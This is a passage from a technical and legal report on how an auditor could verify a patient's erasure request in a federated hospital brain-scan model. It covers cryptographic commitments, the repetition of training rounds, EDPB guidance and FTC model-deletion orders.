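The auditor can check that the new model has replaced the old one by comparing the hash of the model file in use at each hospital with the hash of the new model. A hospital that has adapted the model to its own scanners will have a different hash in any case, so it has to show that it repeated the adaptation from the new model. The company that built a product from an adapted model may refuse to cooperate, because it never signed the federation's agreement. The auditor would then need the authority's powers to go further.

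This kind of audit is good at finding mistakes, because the records of several departments and organisations have to match. It is much worse at catching a hospital that lies consistently about its own training data, since nobody else has seen that data.

### The same audit with commitments made before training

Suppose that each hospital committed to its scans before the first round. It hashed each scan with a separate random number, then hashed the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash was left, which takes 11 steps for 2,000 scans. It sent this final hash to the other hospitals. The hospital can later prove that a particular scan was on its list by revealing the scan, its random number and 11 other hashes, without showing anyone the other 1,999 scans.

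When the patient asks for erasure, the hospital can prove in this way that all six scans were on the list. But once the hospital deletes a scan, nobody can recalculate its hash, so the auditor, or an independent person the auditor trusts, has to check the six entries before deletion. Article 17 requires erasure without undue delay, so the federation needs to arrange this check before any request arrives.

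For the retraining, the hospital commits to its remaining 1,994 scans. If it reuses their random numbers, the auditor can confirm that the old and new lists of hashes differ only in the six removed entries, without looking at any other patient's scan. The hospital could not have changed the first list after training began, whereas with ordinary logs it could have edited both lists before the audit.

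The hospital could still train on scans that are not on its list. A zero-knowledge proof of training would rule this out but is not yet practical for a model of this size, so the auditor can have the hospital repeat some of the training instead. During retraining, every hospital commits to each update it sends and records the starting model, the order of the scans and any random choices. The auditor later picks rounds at random and watches the hospital repeat them on its own computers, using only the listed scans.

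If the hospital had secretly used the deleted scans in 50 of 500 rounds, checking 20 rounds at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. With only five such rounds, the chance would fall to 19%, yet those five could still leave a trace in the model if they came near the end of training. The check also requires computers to reproduce their earlier results closely enough to reveal the effect of six scans among 2,000, and any tolerance for rounding leaves some room for forgery.

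Commitments hardly help an auditor verify deletion claims. A commitment can prove that the hospital had a scan on a certain date, but not that the hospital has since deleted it, so the auditor still has to search storage systems and read backup schedules.

Cryptographic checks are also of limited use in preventing the scans from returning. This is most likely to happen by accident, when the hospital exports brain scans from its archive a year later to train the next version and includes the patient's originals. A note in her medical file that excludes it from such exports is simpler than any cryptographic check, and the auditor can test it by running an export and looking for her scans.

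Verifying a deletion is harder if the federation never stops training. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a continually trained model has no final version, and that each version depends on all the earlier ones. The auditor would have to trace the version in use back to one that had not yet learned from the patient's scans, and check all the training since then.

A federation that has already trained its model cannot make up for missing commitments. It can commit now to the scans it says it used, but this only prevents it from changing its account later.

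### What authorities can already demand

European authorities already have the powers they need for most of this. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them carry out data-protection audits, inspect premises and equipment, and order a controller to provide information. Paragraphs 54 to 58 of the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* describe the evidence they should look for when a controller claims that its model is anonymous.

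The first step is to check that the developers built the model as planned. Authorities should ask whether anyone inside or outside the organisation has audited the documents and assessed how well the chosen measures reduce the likelihood of identification. This can include code review reports and a theoretical analysis of why the measures should work.

Authorities should then look at how many tests the controller ran, how often, how good they were and what they covered. The EDPB lists tests of whether an attacker can infer attributes or membership, extract data, get the model to reproduce training examples, or reconstruct data from it. It adds that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". A membership-inference test that failed to find the patient in March is therefore not evidence that the model would resist a stronger attack published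 in June. The level of testing can also depend on who has access to the model.

Ideally, the controller's documentation includes:

- any data-protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not carrying one out
- advice from the data protection officer
- the measures taken at each stage to keep personal data out of the model, and the threats they address
- evidence of the model's resistance to attacks, including who tested it, when, how and with what results
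- what the controller told deployers or the people concerned about these measures and the remaining risks

The evidence of resistance may include the ratio of training data to parameters. With 10,000 scans and a network as large as the prostate model, the hospitals' model would have 760 parameters per scan. This suggests that it has room to memorise some scans, but an auditor couldn't tell from the ratio whether it memorised hers.

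An authority can treat missing or unconvincing records as a breach of the controller's duty of accountability under Article 5(2), so it does not have to prove that the patient's data is still in the model.

The EDPB's list is neither binding nor complete, and it covers the state of a model rather than the removal of one person's data. It would help the auditor judge whether the new model still contains personal data, but it doesn't require proof that the removal ran on the right scans or that the other hospitals replaced their copies. For those claims, the auditor would have to rely on the general duty of accountability and on what the hospitals agreed among themselves.

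### How controllers handle erasure in practice

The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) suggests that many organisations would fail an audit before the auditor examined the model. Thirty-two supervisory authorities spent 2025 examining how controllers handle erasure requests. They contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 responses, 431 from the public sector. Nine authorities conducted formal investigations. The others mainly gathered facts by questionnaire, and a few let controllers answer anonymously, so the findings rest largely on what controllers said about themselves.

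Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. They identified seven recurring problems:

1. no documented or up-to-date procedure for requests
2. little or no staff training
3. too little information for the people concerned
4. misuse of the exceptions, or uncertainty about them
5. unclear retention periods
6. failure to deal with backups
7. weak anonymisation in place of deletion

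Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers excluded them from erasure by default without giving a reason, or waited until a newer backup overwrote the old one. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, but in those cases it expects the organisation to keep track of erasure requests and, as far as possible, apply them again to any system it restores.

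Restoring a database from an old backup means repeating any deletions made since. If the federation's coordinator restored an old checkpoint after a crash, it would have to repeat the whole process of removing a patient's influence from the model. Some controllers replace a person's data in a backup with random characters, but this wouldn't work for a checkpoint, because no particular parameters belong to one patient.

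Controllers that anonymised data instead of deleting it often did so badly. Some only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which does not satisfy the GDPR. A federation that responds to a deletion request by declaring its model anonymous is making a similar claim, but a model is much harder to inspect than the data those controllers held.

The main report covers ordinary records, which are the easy part of the patient's request, and does not discuss AI models. Even with these records, some controllers had trouble locating all of a person's data, and one assumed that the right did not cover emails. If a hospital cannot find every copy of a scan, even the best removal method will be given the wrong inputs.

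About 70% of the controllers received fewer than ten requests a year. If all ten hospitals did too, they would receive fewer than 100 a year in total, few enough for someone to check each one by hand.

The EDPB also praises controllers whose software automatically records each deletion, and those that test their staff with fake requests. An auditor could extend the second practice by having a volunteer let one hospital include her scans in the training data and later ask for their erasure, without the staff knowing that it was a test. The auditor would know what should happen and could follow the request through every party. This would test the federation's procedure, but would not show whether it had worked for any other patient.

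### Deleting the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has several times ordered companies to delete entire models. Deleting the whole model makes some of the hardest checks unnecessary, because nobody has to establish whether a removal method worked or whether the result meets a bound. The auditor still has to check whether every copy is gone.

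The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum is an early example. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The order gave the company 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, so even a small contribution from that data was enough to require deletion.

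Everalbum had to swear in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had complied with the deletion terms, which required no technical test or inspection. A year later, it had to submit a sworn report on its compliance with each part of the order. The FTC could also ask for further reports and records, due within ten days, interview willing staff and have its own people pose as customers. If another law required Everalbum to keep something, the company had to describe what it was keeping and why, then confirm the deletion under oath within 30 days of that obligation ending.

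Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company, by then called Paravision, said it had already deleted the data and algorithms. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* includes a May 2021 letter in which the FTC promised to publish the company's compliance report, except for confidential business information. Paravision's redacted report addresses each part of the order. The public can therefore read what the company says it did, but the main evidence is still the company's own account.

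A sworn statement can cover secret copies, which the cryptographic proofs cannot rule out, and it gives the signer a strong reason to look for them. The ten hospitals' agreement could similarly require a named officer at each hospital to confirm in writing that it has replaced the old model and deleted its copies.

Other FTC orders have followed the same pattern. Weight Watchers had to delete personal data collected from young children without parental consent, delete any models built on that data, and pay a $1.5 million penalty, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its facial-recognition system and algorithms developed with them, and direct third parties to do the same. HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid had 60 days to identify the companies that had received images and instruct them to delete the files. The patient's hospital would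 have to do much the same for recipients of the old model, although sending the instruction would not prove that the recipients had deleted it.

The FTC may be moving away from this remedy. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although he added that all options remained available.

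The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. Nine days later, Clarifai told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos. It said that it had not shared the data with anyone else. Twelve years after Clarifai received the photos, it is unknown whether models derived from the deleted models still exist elsewhere.

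Deleting the model makes sense for the ten hospitals if most of the data were unlawful or if they can retrain quickly, but hardly as a response to a request to delete six scans.

### When the evidence has to be deleted too

Secure aggregation prevents an auditor from tracing each hospital's contribution to the model. Turning it off for the audit would expose every hospital's updates, including those of the nine hospitals not involved in the deletion request.

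Hospitals can publish homomorphic hashes of their updates, and an auditor can check that these combine to the hash of the published sum. The auditor then visits a hospital to repeat selected rounds and check that its scans produce the update whose hash it published. The updates and scans never leave the hospital. If the auditor takes away only the results of the checks, there is also less risk of anyone reconstructing patients' scans from the evidence.

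When the participants are phones, an auditor cannot visit their millions of owners, and the coordinator may not know which phones took part. Realistically, the auditor can check only the program that processed the phones' data. Google's newer keyboard system records this program in a public log.

To let an auditor repeat any of the 500 rounds, the federation has to keep the starting model for each one, about 15 GB in total for a network the size of the prostate model. These models help to prove that the federation left out the first patient's scans, but they also reflect the scans of everyone who remains, so when a second patient asks for erasure, the federation has to delete the models as well.

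The best compromise is to audit soon after retraining and then delete the intermediate models, keeping only their hashes and the auditor's signed findings. Anyone who reviews the case later will have to trust the first auditor, because the evidence will no longer exist.

The record of a deletion request is also sensitive personal data, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the coordinator and the other participants can see an unlearning request. The GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate compliance, but also to keep only the personal data they need, for only as long as they need it. The Everalbum order gave more weight to evidence, requiring the company to create compliance records for ten years and keep each one for five.

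Her hospital can reasonably keep the request, its answer and the dates for as long as she could bring a legal claim, since Article 17 makes an exception for data needed for such claims. It doesn't need to keep the six scans for this purpose. The coordinator and the other hospitals need only a case number.

To keep her scans from returning to training, the hospital has to keep a record of her objection. If it still has her medical file, a note there adds little to what it already knows about her. If it no longer has the file or any other copy of the scans, it has nothing to put back. Another hospital that has treated her could still add its own scans of her to a later version of the model. To prevent this, her hospital would have to tell the others who she is, which would reveal to most of them that she had a brain tumour.
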